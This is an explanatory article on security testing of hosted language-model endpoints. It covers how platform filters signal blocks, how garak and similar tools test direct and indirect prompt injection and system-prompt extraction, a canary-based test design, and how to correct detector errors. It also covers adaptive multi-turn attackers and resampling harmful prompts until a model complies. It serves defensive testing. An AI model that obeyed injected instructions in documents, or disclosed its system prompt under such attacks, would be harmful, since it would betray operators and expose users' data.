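# Security scanning of externally hosted AI model endpoints

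## What a hosted endpoint shows an outside tester

In a security scan of a hosted AI model, a tester sends test prompts to a model on someone else's servers and judges it by its replies. Many organisations rent language models hosted like this. The company that runs the servers, called the platform, may not be the company that made the model. Google, for example, sells access to Anthropic's Claude models alongside its own Gemini models. The tester reaches the model through an endpoint, a network address that accepts requests and returns replies.

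An endpoint gives a tester black-box access, which means the tester sees only inputs and outputs, not the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), its internal activations (the values it computes while producing a reply) or its training data. A tester with white-box access can examine the weights and activations directly. A black-box tester has to infer the causes of a reply from the reply itself, and several components besides the model shape each reply. If a scanner sends a probe (a prompt written to test for one kind of failure) and gets a refusal, the model may have refused, or a filter may have stopped the prompt before the model ran. A developer who wants to rely on that refusal needs to know which component produced it.

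### The path of one request

The platform first checks who is calling. On Amazon Bedrock, the model service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the caller needs permission for the `bedrock:InvokeModel` action, according to AWS's *BedrockRuntime / Client / converse*. Microsoft's service accepts a key in the request header, and Hugging Face, which hosts and distributes models, issues tokens. A request that fails this check never reaches the model, so a scan should leave it out of its counts.

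The next component is the platform filter, a classifier outside the model that blocks or flags prompts or replies. AWS and Microsoft both call a configurable set of these filters a guardrail. According to AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, which covers Bedrock's standard request format, the guardrail does not evaluate results from outside tools, the developer's tool definitions, or the arguments that the model writes when it calls a tool. It also skips the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, unless the developer marks that text for checking. If the developer marks any block in the messages, the guardrail ignores the unmarked blocks, although AWS adds that a word filter may still read them.

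Microsoft's guardrails scan different parts of a conversation. According to Microsoft's guide to configuring them, the filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm scan the latest user message, and the detector for instructions hidden in documents scans text that the developer has placed between document tags. The choice of what to scan matters for prompt injection, in which text from a user or a document makes a model follow instructions its operator did not authorise. Bedrock's guardrail does not scan a hostile document that enters the conversation as a tool result, so a test that pastes the same document into the user's message tests a different defence.

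The model then receives the system prompt and the user's message together. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), a sampling step picks one, and the process repeats until the reply ends. Each reply is therefore one of many possible replies to the same request. The temperature setting controls how random each pick is, and so how much those replies may differ.

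A second platform filter can check the finished reply before the customer receives it. If the platform streams the reply in pieces, however, a tester may receive part of a text that the filter later rejects. Azure sends segments until its filter detects something, and Bedrock offers a mode in which the guardrail runs in the background while the model responds. Platforms may also log traffic to look for abuse, as Google Cloud does with prompts that its classifiers flag as suspicious.

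### What the reply contains

Besides the text, a reply normally includes a stop reason, token counts and some measure of delay. AWS's *MessageStopEvent* lists nine stop reasons for Bedrock, including a natural end, a length limit, a tool call, two kinds of malformed output and two related to filtering. A failed request returns an error code instead.

Some endpoints also return log-probabilities. A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to a token. With the natural logarithm, a probability of 0.5 becomes about −0.69 and a probability of 1 becomes 0. OpenAI's documented response format, which other companies copy, has a `logprobs` field for these values, but it is often empty. When the values are present, they are far more useful than text because they show how strongly the model favoured a token, which a tester could otherwise estimate only by sending the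 request many times.

Delay is harder to interpret because it combines the time several components take, and an outside tester who sees only the total can't tell how much each one contributed. In AWS's example of a blocked prompt, the whole call took 721 milliseconds, of which the guardrail accounted for 240. Microsoft says its guardrails add roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds per checkpoint.

Hosted endpoints mostly don't show their filter scores. Microsoft returns only a label (safe, low, medium or high) for each category of harm. Google returns numerical scores in some cases. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* shows a blocked reply with a probability score of about 0.95 for dangerous content and a severity score of about 0.43. But from Gemini 2.5 Flash onwards, the configurable filters are off by default and return no scores while off. The same page's sample instructions still give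 a medium threshold as the default, so a tester should set the threshold explicitly and record it.

### Four hosting arrangements

Most commercial use runs through shared services that charge by the token, such as Amazon Bedrock and what is now Microsoft Foundry. Microsoft's documentation still uses "Azure OpenAI" and "Azure AI" in places. Google's service was called Vertex AI until 2026, when Google renamed it the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, according to The Next Web's *Google just launched its agentic enterprise play*. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still used the new name on 23 November 2026.

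On a shared service, the model's maker determines the weights, while the platform runs the servers, the identity check and any compulsory filters. The customer writes the system prompt, chooses the sampling settings where the model allows it, and adjusts some of the filters, though how many depends on the platform. A Bedrock guardrail runs on a Converse call when the customer includes it. Microsoft assigns a default guardrail to every model and lets only approved customers turn off the main harm filters. Google does not let customers change its filters against child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal information.

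A dedicated endpoint gives the customer more control. With Hugging Face's Inference Endpoints, the customer chooses the model repository and who can reach the endpoint, and Hugging Face runs the model on servers that it controls and sets aside for that model. Hugging Face's *Security & Compliance* describes three access levels. A public endpoint answers anyone on the internet without authentication, a protected one requires a Hugging Face token, and a private one accepts only connections through a private link inside AWS or Azure. If the model is openly published, the customer can also download the same files and study them with white-box methods, although the endpoint's replies alone do not prove that the server runs those files.

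A router adds another company between the tester and the model. Hugging Face's *Inference Providers* passes requests through Hugging Face's proxy to partners such as Groq, Together and Cerebras, which run the models. By default the router chooses the fastest provider available for the model and switches if that provider becomes unavailable. A scan that sends several hundred prompts to one model name could therefore reach more than one company, each with its own server software and perhaps its own filters. The tester can prevent this by appending the provider's name to the model's name. If the customer supplies its own account key for a provider, Hugging Face substitutes that key when it forwards the request, and the provider sends the bill, according to Hugging Face's *Pricing and Billing*.

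Undocumented resellers look similar from the customer's side, but the customer cannot find out where the request goes. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines a shadow API as a service that sells access to well-known proprietary models on its own credentials, does not disclose its upstream route and bypasses the model maker's regional restrictions. The researchers found 17 shadow APIs in the code of 187 research papers, and individuals with no transparent identity ran 15 of them. Some resellers may also misstate which model they serve.

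Any intermediary that decrypts requests before forwarding them controls every layer that the customer thinks it has set. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) lists system prompts, source code and tool calls among the data such a router can read in plain text. It also cites a measurement of 428 routers, of which 9 inserted malicious tool calls and 18 abused credentials in transit. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sent identical requests to 20 relays and to the official services. They confirmed no injected content in 3,332 screened replies, but their requests were harmless and unconnected to each other, so they could have missed an attack that waits for credentials or a long agent session.

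Their other findings affect how far testers can trust response fields. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for the same request. The relays may have added hidden instructions or altered the accounting, and testers can't tell which from the counts. An intermediary's token count is self-reported, so it is evidence only when compared with a count from the official service. Four relays also returned tool calls that the request had expressly disabled in the first round of tests, but none did in the second.

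### How each platform marks a blocked request

Azure's signal for a blocked prompt is the most conspicuous. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, the call fails with HTTP status 400 and the error code `content_filter`. When the filter stops a reply instead, the call succeeds with status 200 and `finish_reason` is `content_filter`. Scanners can easily miss a third case, in which the filter is down or too slow. Azure then completes the request without it and puts an error message inside the `content_filter_results` object. A harmful reply is evidence that the filter let something through only if that object contains no error.

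When a guardrail blocks content, Bedrock returns an ordinary reply with the stop reason `guardrail_intervened`. The text is a sentence that the customer wrote in advance. In AWS's example of a blocked prompt, all three token counts are zero, which is consistent with the model never having run. A guardrail that masks personal details, such as by replacing a name with a placeholder, produces the same stop reason but returns a usable answer. The trace, a detailed record of the guardrail's decisions, distinguishes the two cases, but the customer must switch it on. Bedrock's list of stop reasons also includes `content_filtered`, so a scanner should log the exact string.

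When Google's platform blocks a prompt, it returns a `blockReason` inside the `promptFeedback` field and, according to Google Cloud, omits the list of candidate replies. When it blocks a reply, it returns an empty candidate whose `finishReason` gives the cause: `SAFETY` for the configurable filters, `SPII` for sensitive personal information, `RECITATION` for text that may repeat a source, and `PROHIBITED_CONTENT` for material that Google never allows.

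Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a classifier that checks images in requests to Claude models for child sexual abuse material, separately from Anthropic's own filters. A request it blocks returns status 200 with a `promptFeedback` field. The classifier does not check text, so it cannot be the reason a text probe was blocked. One of the page's two sample messages misspells the block reason as `PROHIBTED_CONTENT`. If the live service does the same, a scanner that looks for the exact correct spelling could miss the block.

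Hugging Face's pages for Inference Providers and Inference Endpoints define no filter signal of their own. Inference Providers is a router, so the response depends on the provider that handles the request. The router offers OpenAI's format for chat, which includes `content_filter` as a possible stop reason, but providers need not use OpenAI's terms. In Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation*, a sample reply from Together ends with `eos_token` where OpenAI would write `stop`. Other routers do define a filter signal. OpenRouter, for example, returns status 403 with a reason when its own guardrail stops a request before any provider sees it.

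These differences can distort the data a scan collects. If a script discards every HTTP error as a network fault, it will omit the prompts that Azure blocked. If it counts only HTTP errors as blocks, it will miss the prompts that Google blocked and will probably record Bedrock's prepared sentence as a refusal by the model.

### Customers and outsiders

Most of these signals reach the customer who configured the deployment. An outside tester may have only an ordinary key to someone else's deployment, or access only to the finished application, and sees only what the operator chooses to pass on. If the operator omits the stop reason, the tester can't distinguish AWS's sample block message, "Sorry, I can't answer questions about heavy metal music", from a model's refusal.

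Microsoft lets a customer choose a different guardrail for each request through a request header and, with the necessary approval, set a model's filter to annotate content without blocking it. The customer can then send one probe under two settings and see what the model itself produces. On Bedrock, the trace contains the model's output before masking, so a customer testing for leaks can see that the model disclosed a name even if the delivered reply hid it. AWS warns that the trace is itself sensitive for this reason. AWS's *Inference using Converse API* also describes a field that customers can use to label their test traffic and filter their logs by that label.

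Even the customer sometimes cannot tell why a request was refused. On Microsoft's support forum, dw-eastwind (2026), who develops a quotation system for industrial safety equipment, reported in *Azure OpenAI API* that a routine product search failed with status 400 and the code `content_filter`. The code shows that a platform filter blocked the search, presumably in error. On the same forum, Mujtaba (2026), in *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, described a plain-text refusal to help with medical appointment booking, although the violence and self-harm filters were already at their most permissive setting. The text alone does not show whether the model or another layer produced the refusal. Each case rests on a single, unverified user report, but a scanner will encounter both kinds of response.

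### Two neighbouring kinds of scan

Scanning can also mean examining model files before anyone runs them, which is different from testing a live endpoint. Promptfoo's *How to Red Team Foundation Models*, a guide to an open-source testing tool, covers both. One command sends hostile prompts to a live model, and another, ModelAudit, searches stored files for malicious code. Such code is often in pickle files, a Python format that can execute instructions when a program loads it. Hugging Face runs malware and pickle scans on the repositories it hosts. Outside testers can't scan proprietary models on Bedrock or Azure this way because they don't have the files. Even when the files are available, finding no malicious code in them is no evidence that the model will resist a hostile prompt.

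The other activity searches the internet for AI servers that their owners left open. Help Net Security's *AIMap* describes a tool by Aashiq Ramachandran of the security firm Bishop Fox that queries an index of internet-connected machines and then tries each server's list of models. Status 200 means that anyone may use the server, and 401 or 403 means that the owner has set up authentication. (OpenRouter's 403 for a blocked prompt has quite another meaning, so a scanner needs the message as well as the number.)

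*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) cites a count by Mysterium VPN of 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, of which 2% had an authentication gate. Mysterium sells security products, and a search for exposed servers will find few locked ones, so the 2% describes the servers found in that search, not AI hosting in general. It has little bearing on Bedrock or Azure, which check every caller. But such a search would count a public Hugging Face endpoint as unprotected, because its owner chose not to require a token.

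The table shows which observable is relevant to each security question. A canary is a unique string that the tester plants, and if it appears in a reply, that proves a leak. A reference endpoint is a trusted copy of a model that the tester compares with a suspect one.

| Security question | What the tester can observe | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Did a filter or the model refuse? | Stop reason, error code, block field | Most filter scores |
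| Can text in a document redirect the model? | Reply text and tool calls | Whether a filter read the document, unless the customer has a trace |
| Does the service refuse the same request every time? | Share of refusals over many identical requests | The cause of each change, if the reply has no filter signal |
| Does the model repeat private or memorised text? | A canary or a known passage in the reply | The rest of the training data |
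| Do replies give away part of the weights? | Log-probabilities, where the endpoint returns them | Most of the weights |
| Can one customer learn about another's prompts? | Delay; size and timing of encrypted traffic | The contents of the platform's cache |
| Does the endpoint serve the model it names? | Replies and log-probabilities, beside those of a reference endpoint | The model files on the server |
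| Does an intermediary alter requests or usage figures? | Tool calls that the request disabled; token counts beside the official service's | The request that the intermediary forwards |
| Does a secret trigger set off harmful behaviour? | Replies to the triggers that the tester tries | Every trigger that the tester does not try |
| Does the server admit callers without a key? | HTTP status 200, or 401 and 403 | Whether other paths on the server follow the same rule |
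| Does the model file contain malicious code? | Nothing reliable through the endpoint; this needs the file | The file itself |

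## Prompt injection: a garak scan of a hosted endpoint

garak is a free command-line scanner that NVIDIA, the chip maker, maintains. It sends sets of test prompts to a language model, checks the replies automatically and reports what share of them looked like failures. Its README lists some twenty families of probes, from requests for malware to attempts to make a model recite its training data, and several of them test for prompt injection. The example in this section is a scan of one model on Amazon Bedrock.

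### From command to report

To start the scan, the tester stores a Bedrock API key and runs garak with `bedrock` as the target type, the model's identifier as the target name, and a list of probes. Without a list, garak runs every probe that is active by default.

garak calls the component that connects to the target a generator. According to garak's reference documentation, a generator can wrap a raw model, a chatbot endpoint or even a dialogue system that contains no language model. The README for version 0.15.0 describes generators for Bedrock, OpenAI, Cohere, Groq, Replicate, NVIDIA's own NIM service and Hugging Face (including private endpoints), and a general one for any web service that returns plain text or JSON. It has no entry for Azure or Google. But 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for AI models that Mozilla started, has built a scanning application on top of garak, and 0DIN's *Scanner*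 lists Azure OpenAI as a supported provider. It reaches Google's models through LiteLLM, a library that converts requests between companies' formats.

The Bedrock generator uses the standard Converse format. By default, garak sets the temperature to 0.7 and limits each reply to 150 tokens, or a little over 100 English words. That limit can hide failures, because a model that summarises a document before following an instruction hidden in it may reach the limit before the evidence appears. The generator's listed settings don't include a guardrail, so the scan probably tests the model without the one the customer's application uses.

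The `promptinject` probes test direct injection, in which the user types the unauthorised instruction. garak inserts plain-text commands into requests for harmless information and checks whether the model repeats a particular string. The `latentinjection` probes test indirect injection, in which the instruction sits inside a document, web page or search result the model processes. garak builds these prompts from a task (such as summarising a text), some ordinary context and the injected instruction. An attacker using indirect injection needs no access to the application. For example, a job applicant could hide an instruction in a CV that an employer's model will summarise.

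According to garak's documentation, a component called the harness runs the probes and looks up the detectors each probe's author chose for it. A detector scores each reply between 0 and 1, and garak's default threshold for a hit, meaning a successful attack, is 0.5. The default configuration also asks for five replies to each prompt, because replies to the same prompt may differ. (The README still gives ten as the default, so a tester should check the number in the run's report.) The Bedrock generator gets one reply per request, so garak sends each prompt five times. Probes that can adjust their number of prompts aim for at most 256, which comes to up to 1,280 requests for one probe.

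During a scan, garak prints one line for each combination of probe and detector. garak's *Reading the results* gives a 2023 example, a scan of the small model GPT-2 for profanity. One keyword detector passed 17 of 20 replies, a failure rate of 15%, while another passed the same 20 replies without a failure. A tester who quotes a failure rate should therefore name the detector as well as the probe. garak also writes a report file that, according to its *FAQ*, contains the model's parameters, every prompt, every reply and the scores. The platform's stop reason is not on that list, so a tester who needs to know whether a filter or the model refused may have to log it separately.

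In the same FAQ, garak's developers answer "No" when asked whether the results have scientific validity. They explain that a higher pass rate is better, but scores from different probes have no common scale. For example, two entries in the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID, 2026) cover Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905, a Moonshot AI model that Together AI hosted. The model passed 215 of 256 attempts on a probe that hides an instruction among snippets of factual text, but only 55 of 256 on a probe that hides the instruction in a text for translation into French. The attack success rates are 16% and 79%, though both probes test indirect injection and use a detector that searches for trigger strings. Part of the gap may come from the detector, since a faithful translation could copy the trigger string along with the rest of the document. A tester would have to read the replies to find out.

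garak can also compare a score with those of a reference group of recent models. garak's *Calibration* describes the result as a Z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the target's pass rate lies above or below the group's average. A model can have an excellent Z-score and still fail most of a probe if the other models failed even more of it.

### What a bare endpoint lacks

Prompt injection requires an operator who sets the rules and someone else who gets the model to break them. A customer who rents a model and sends it test prompts is both. The endpoint has no secrets, documents or tools until the customer supplies them. If the customer asks for a certain string and the model prints it, the model has only followed its operator's instructions.

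garak deals with this by inventing an application. Its default system prompt is a placeholder that tells the model it is an AI model and that this is a system prompt. For its tests of system-prompt extraction, garak takes sample system prompts from datasets on Hugging Face, gives them to the model and then tries to get them back. Such tests measure how a model tends to behave in a typical application. The customer's own prompt, documents, tools and filters are absent, so the result can't show whether the customer's application leaks.

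*Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* (2026), by garak's developers, says that "a target is rarely just a model". It describes an experimental mode, still incomplete in July 2026, that first records what a model does without any attack, so that the tester can tell whether the attack made a difference. Red Hat and Microsoft also separate the model from the system around it. In Red Hat's *Chapter 5. Test model safety with automated risk assessment*, the user can target either a bare model endpoint or a model combined with guardrails. Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications* recommends testing the base model with its safety system through an API endpoint, and the finished application through its user interface. It also asks testers to report which endpoint they used, a detail that published scans often lack.

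### A small canary test

Suppose a supplier of machine parts plans an assistant that answers questions about delivery notes. The tester writes a system prompt that describes this job and contains a random string as a canary, labelled as an internal code the assistant must not disclose. garak's `system_prompt` setting passes this prompt to a chat model unless the probe supplies its own.

The tester then writes 40 delivery notes and adds to each a sentence telling the model to end its reply with a second random string, the marker. The marker is harmless, and no honest answer about a delivery needs it. garak's *Writing a Probe* explains how to package such prompts as a new probe. The complete test has four parts:

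| Part of the test | What the tester sends | What counts as a hit |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, control | Ordinary questions about deliveries | The canary |
| Direct, attack | User messages that ask for the hidden instructions | The canary |
| Indirect, control | Delivery notes without the added sentence | The marker or the canary |
| Indirect, attack | The same notes with the added sentence | The marker or the canary |

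The controls show whether the assistant reveals the canary in answers to ordinary questions. If it does, finding the canary in responses to the direct attacks is little evidence that the attacks worked. The tester should also put the notes in the same part of the request as the real application will, because platform filters do not scan every part.

Searching for the exact canary string is better than using garak's own detector for leaked system prompts. garak scores a reply by the proportion of the system prompt's short character sequences that appear in it. This works well when a model recites most of its instructions with a few words changed. But if a model reveals a 12-character canary from a 600-character prompt in the middle of a long answer, the overlap may be far below the 0.5 threshold, and garak would count the most important leak of the scan as a pass.

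The exact search also gives wrong results. A model may quote the marker while warning the user about a suspicious instruction in a delivery note, which gives a false positive (a hit where the attack failed). If a model follows the instruction but puts spaces between the marker's characters, or reaches the token limit halfway through the marker, the result is a false negative (a pass where the attack worked).

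A model that prints the marker has followed text that its operator did not authorise. This is a model failure, and whether it would hurt the supplier depends on the application. If the assistant can send email and the software carries out every tool call without asking anyone, a delivery note containing hostile instructions could cause the assistant to send customer records to a stranger. The same failure does much less damage if the software only displays text to a clerk, who decides what to do with it. Carrying out harmful tool calls without approval is an application failure, which the supplier can fix without changing the model.

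The same distinction applies to a leaked canary. The model has disclosed text that the operator told it to withhold, but keeping a real password in a system prompt is the operator's mistake, and switching models won't fully fix it.

### Correcting for the detector's errors

For the indirect attacks, the tester collects five replies to each of the 40 notes, for a total of 200. If the detector flags 46 of them, the raw attack success rate is 46/200, or 23%.

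To measure the detector's errors, the tester reads a sample of replies without looking at the detector's verdicts. Suppose that the model resisted the instruction in 100 of these replies and that the detector flagged 8 of them, a false-positive rate (FPR) of 8%. In another 50 the model obeyed, and the detector missed 10, a false-negative rate (FNR) of 20%. The flagged replies in the scan are then a mixture of real successes that the detector caught and failed attacks that it flagged by mistake:

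raw rate = true rate × (1 − FNR) + (1 − true rate) × FPR

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (raw rate − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR) = (0.23 − 0.08) / (1 − 0.08 − 0.20) = 0.15 / 0.72 ≈ 0.208

The corrected rate is 20.8%, or about 42 replies. The change is small because the detector's errors partly cancel. It flagged about 13 replies by mistake and missed about 8 real successes. The errors cancel much less at other rates; with the same detector, the correction would lower a raw rate of 10% to 2.8% and raise a raw rate of 60% to 72%. A raw rate below 8% would give a negative corrected rate, which would mean that chance or a poorly matched sample had distorted the figures. The corrected rate is also uncertain because the labelled sample contains only 50 successes.

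garak's developers publish error measurements for some detectors, though they have not evaluated all of them. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* defines recall as the share of real failures that the detector finds, so the false-negative rate is one minus the recall for hits. Precision, the share of flagged replies that are real failures, is easy to misuse here. It depends on how common failures were in the benchmark, and one minus precision is not the false-positive rate. The tester needs the recall for passes, which the same file lists, and subtracts that from one. Where garak has these measurements and at least 30 results, it also uses them to correct the confidence intervals in its reports.

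In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) tested garak 0.13.2 on three models accessed through Microsoft's platform. They set the temperature to 0 and collected about 23,000 replies across 25 attack categories. They then scored the replies with both garak's own detectors and a judge (a language model used as a detector). The detectors and the judge disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 categories, and on more than half in six of those.

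A more careful judge, GPT-5.2, then re-examined the 22 disputed categories. It agreed with garak's detectors 72% of the time and with the first judge 89% of the time. These percentages are approximate, because GPT-5.2 matched a human annotator on 93% of a sample of 200 replies. For garak's direct injection probes, the default detector was 79.7% accurate, and using the first judge raised accuracy to 91.0%. For the indirect probes, the default detector was 89.3% accurate, and the first judge added only two points, although the long prompts in that category cost the most to judge. Garak's simple rules were more accurate than the first judge in four of the 22 categories.

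Correcting a raw rate with an accuracy figure alone gives only a range, because accuracy does not separate false positives from false negatives. At 89.3% accuracy, 10.7% of the verdicts are wrong, so with a raw rate of 23% the true rate could be anywhere from 12.3%, if all the errors were false positives, to 33.7%, if they were all false negatives. For the direct injection detector, which is 79.7% accurate, the range is 2.7% to 43.3%. To get a usable number, a tester has to label some replies by hand.

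### What 0DIN's scorecard omits

0DIN publishes scan results for commercial models. Its scorecard for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 covers 5 scans and 71 reports. It lists 97,372 "total probes", 14,405 "probes passed", an average attack success rate of 14.82%, and an "ASR score" of 14.3%, which 0DIN rates as moderate.

"Passed" on this scorecard seems to mean that the attack worked, because 14,405 is 14.8% of 97,372, almost exactly the average attack success rate. In a garak report, a pass means that the model behaved properly, so a reader who took the word in that sense would conclude that 85% of the attacks had succeeded. "Probes" must mean individual attempts here, since 0DIN advertises only a little over 400 attack probes. The scorecard includes no explanation for the half-point difference between the average rate and the score.

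It lists 25 probes with high success rates, but only by identification code, so a reader can't tell whether the model is weak against injection or against something else, such as requests for dangerous instructions. It doesn't give the hosting platform, the date, the temperature, the system prompt or the detectors' error rates. A raw rate of 14.8% would correct to 9.4% with the detector from the delivery-note example, but to 22% with one that rarely raises false alarms and misses many successes (an FPR of 2% and an FNR of 40%). The very large number of attempts reduces random error but not the detector's bias.

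### Attackers who adapt

Most of garak's probes consist of prompts written before the scan, which garak sends regardless of how the model replies. One exception is `atkgen`, which uses a small language model to react to the target's replies. According to the README, though, `atkgen` is a prototype and mostly keeps no memory of the conversation.

PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source framework for attacking AI systems, goes further by letting a tester give an attacking model a goal and have it converse with the target. The attacking model bases each new message on the target's previous reply, while a scorer checks whether it has reached the goal. Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent offers PyRIT's attacks as a service on the company's platform and reports an attack success rate. PyRIT can also run fixed prompts. Microsoft's *Garak Scenarios* documents a component, modelled on garak's probes, that disguises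 prompts in various text encodings.

Promptfoo, the open-source tool that also scans model files, combines both methods in one run. Its sample configuration includes well-known jailbreak templates (prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety rules) and strategies that rewrite a prompt until it works. The tester also writes a description of the application's purpose, which the tool uses to generate attacks. A separate test, described in Promptfoo's *Prompt Extraction Plugin*, tries to make the model disclose its system prompt.

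For the delivery-note assistant, an adaptive test could find failures that a fixed one misses. A fixed probe for the hidden instructions ends when the assistant refuses. An attacking model could respond to the refusal with a question about which topics the assistant may not discuss, then work towards the canary over several turns. Percentages from the two methods are not directly comparable, because garak divides hits by all attempts, while an adaptive test often counts how many goals the attacker reached within a set number of turns.

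Research on adaptive attackers suggests that a scan that finds nothing using fixed probes is weak evidence of security. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) examined published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and found that attackers who adapted to each defence could get past most of them, including defences that had looked strong against fixed sets of attacks. *Just Ask* (2026) applies the same idea to extracting system prompts, using a software agent that needs only an ordinary user's access. The agent keeps track of which strategies work and chooses its next attempt by a rule that balances reusing successful strategies against trying ones it has hardly used.

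garak's prompts are also public. A model's maker could train the model to refuse them, or a platform could filter them, without making either much safer against a new wording. Failures are more informative than passes for the same reason. If a prompt that anyone can download makes the assistant print the marker, and a person has confirmed that the detector was right, then a real attacker would not need much skill.

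Fixed probes are worth keeping mainly because they catch regressions, changes that make a new version worse than the old one. An adaptive attacker writes different messages each time, so if its success rate rises after an update, the tester can't easily tell whether the model got worse or the attacker wrote better messages. Fixed prompts remove that doubt, so the supplier could run the same 40 delivery notes whenever the model, the system prompt or the guardrail changes. 0DIN's application charts attack success rates over time for this purpose. The comparison is fair only if garak's version, the number of replies, the temperature and the detector also stay the same.

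Suppose the raw rate for the delivery notes rises from 23% to 31% after a model update. If the detector's error rates have not changed, the corrected rate rises from 20.8% to 31.9%, a larger increase than in the raw rate. But the new model may be warning users about suspicious notes more often and quoting the marker when it does. In that case, the detector raises more false alarms, and the model may have improved. The tester has to label a fresh sample of replies to determine whether the model got worse. If an adaptive test later finds an attack that works, the tester can add it to the fixed set and test every later version against it.

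## Refusal consistency: the same request sent twenty times

A model may refuse a harmful request once and answer it the next time, and a scan that sends each prompt once can't detect this. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how often this happens by sending 876 harmful prompts to four open models, twenty times each. Larsen published the study in December 2025 and revised it in October 2026.

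### Larsen's experiment

Larsen tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, which were Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, and Google's Gemma 3 12B. The 876 prompts came from AdvBench (491) and HarmBench (385), two public collections of harmful requests, and contained no jailbreak text. Each model received every prompt 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0) and five seeds, the numbers that start a random number generator. This produced 70,080 replies.

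A judge sorted each reply into one of three categories: refusal, partial help with warnings, or compliance. Larsen then calculated a Safety Stability Index (SSI) for each prompt:

SSI = number of replies in the largest category / total number of replies

One request for copyrighted content, for example, produced 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 compliant ones, so its SSI is 11/20, or 0.55. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its SSI is below 0.8, meaning fewer than 16 of the 20 replies have the same label.

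The index measures consistency, not safety. A prompt that the model answers all 20 times scores a perfect 1.0. A prompt with 19 refusals and one compliant reply scores 0.95 and counts as stable, although an attacker needs only the one reply. Larsen therefore also reports a flip rate, the share of prompts whose replies received at least two different labels. These are the flip rates with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge:

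| Model | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | All 20 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

The last column is higher partly because 20 replies offer more chances for a different label than the five replies at a single temperature.

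At temperature 0 a model always picks the most probable token, so the seed should make no difference. But Llama gave identical text for all five seeds on only 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 on only 17.6%. According to Larsen, this is probably because graphics processors round numbers slightly differently when they handle requests in batches. A customer of a shared endpoint can't control the batches, so temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical replies there either.

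The instability was concentrated in certain subjects. Of the 112 prompts that Larsen's keyword search classed as copyright requests, 89.3% were unstable, while none of the 15 self-harm prompts were. Prompts with openly harmful words such as "bomb" also tended to be more stable. An average flip rate therefore depends heavily on which prompts the tester chooses.

Larsen also checked how often a single reply matches the majority label of a larger set, using only Llama 3.1 8B. With all temperatures pooled, one reply matched the majority of the 20 replies for 92.5% of prompts, three replies for 95.1% and ten for 97.8%. When the temperature was fixed and the larger set was five replies, a single reply matched 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.0. These figures slightly overstate the agreement, because each sample is part of the set it is compared with.

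More seriously, the majority label is the wrong standard for a security test. If a model complies once in 20 tries, the majority label is "refusal", and a test that sends the prompt once and gets a refusal counts as correct. Larsen's estimate of how many tries an attacker would need to get a compliant reply is more relevant. Among the 454 prompt-model combinations with at least one compliant reply, the median was two tries, and 69% needed no more than five. This estimate leaves out every prompt whose failures were too rare to appear in the experiment.

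### How much depends on the judge

Larsen used two judges, and they gave different flip rates for the same replies from Llama 3.1 8B: 32% with Llama 3.1 70B and 27.3% with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Across 35,005 replies from two of the models, the judges agreed 89.1% of the time. Most of those replies were refusals, however, so two judges who applied labels at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 71% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, removes this chance agreement:

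kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.891 − 0.712) / (1 − 0.712) ≈ 0.62

Claude and Llama disagreed most about compliant replies, which matter most. Claude labelled 2,915 replies as compliant and Llama labelled 1,955, but they agreed on only 1,417. Llama classed 940 of the replies that Claude labelled compliant as refusals. If Claude was right, a tester who relied on Llama alone would have missed all 940.

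A judge can also label the same reply differently each time. On 154 prompts, Qwen 2.5 gave identical text for all five seeds at temperature 0, but Claude, the judge, gave mixed labels on nine of them. At least 9 of Qwen's 81 flips at temperature 0 therefore came from the judge. Larsen had left the judge at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably contributed. A tester can reduce this noise by setting the judge's temperature to 0 where possible and judging identical replies only once.

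When Larsen kept only the replies on which both judges agreed, the flip rate for the two models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen warns against attributing the whole drop to judge noise, because the borderline replies on which judges disagree are also where a model's behaviour really varies. The flip rate also depends on how partial answers are counted. Across all four models it averaged 24.9%, but it fell to 17.8% when partial answers counted as compliance and to 11.4% when they counted as refusals.

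Newer judges may do better. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.5 to classify replies to harmful requests as full, partial or no compliance, and GPT-5.5 matched the human labels on 95 of 100 replies. Its kappa with Claude Opus 4.8 was 0.873, but the prompts and definitions differed from Larsen's, so the two kappas are only loosely comparable. GPT-5.5 also refused to classify 0.5% of the replies. A scanner needs a separate label for these refusals, or it may attribute them to the tested model.

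### From local models to hosted ones

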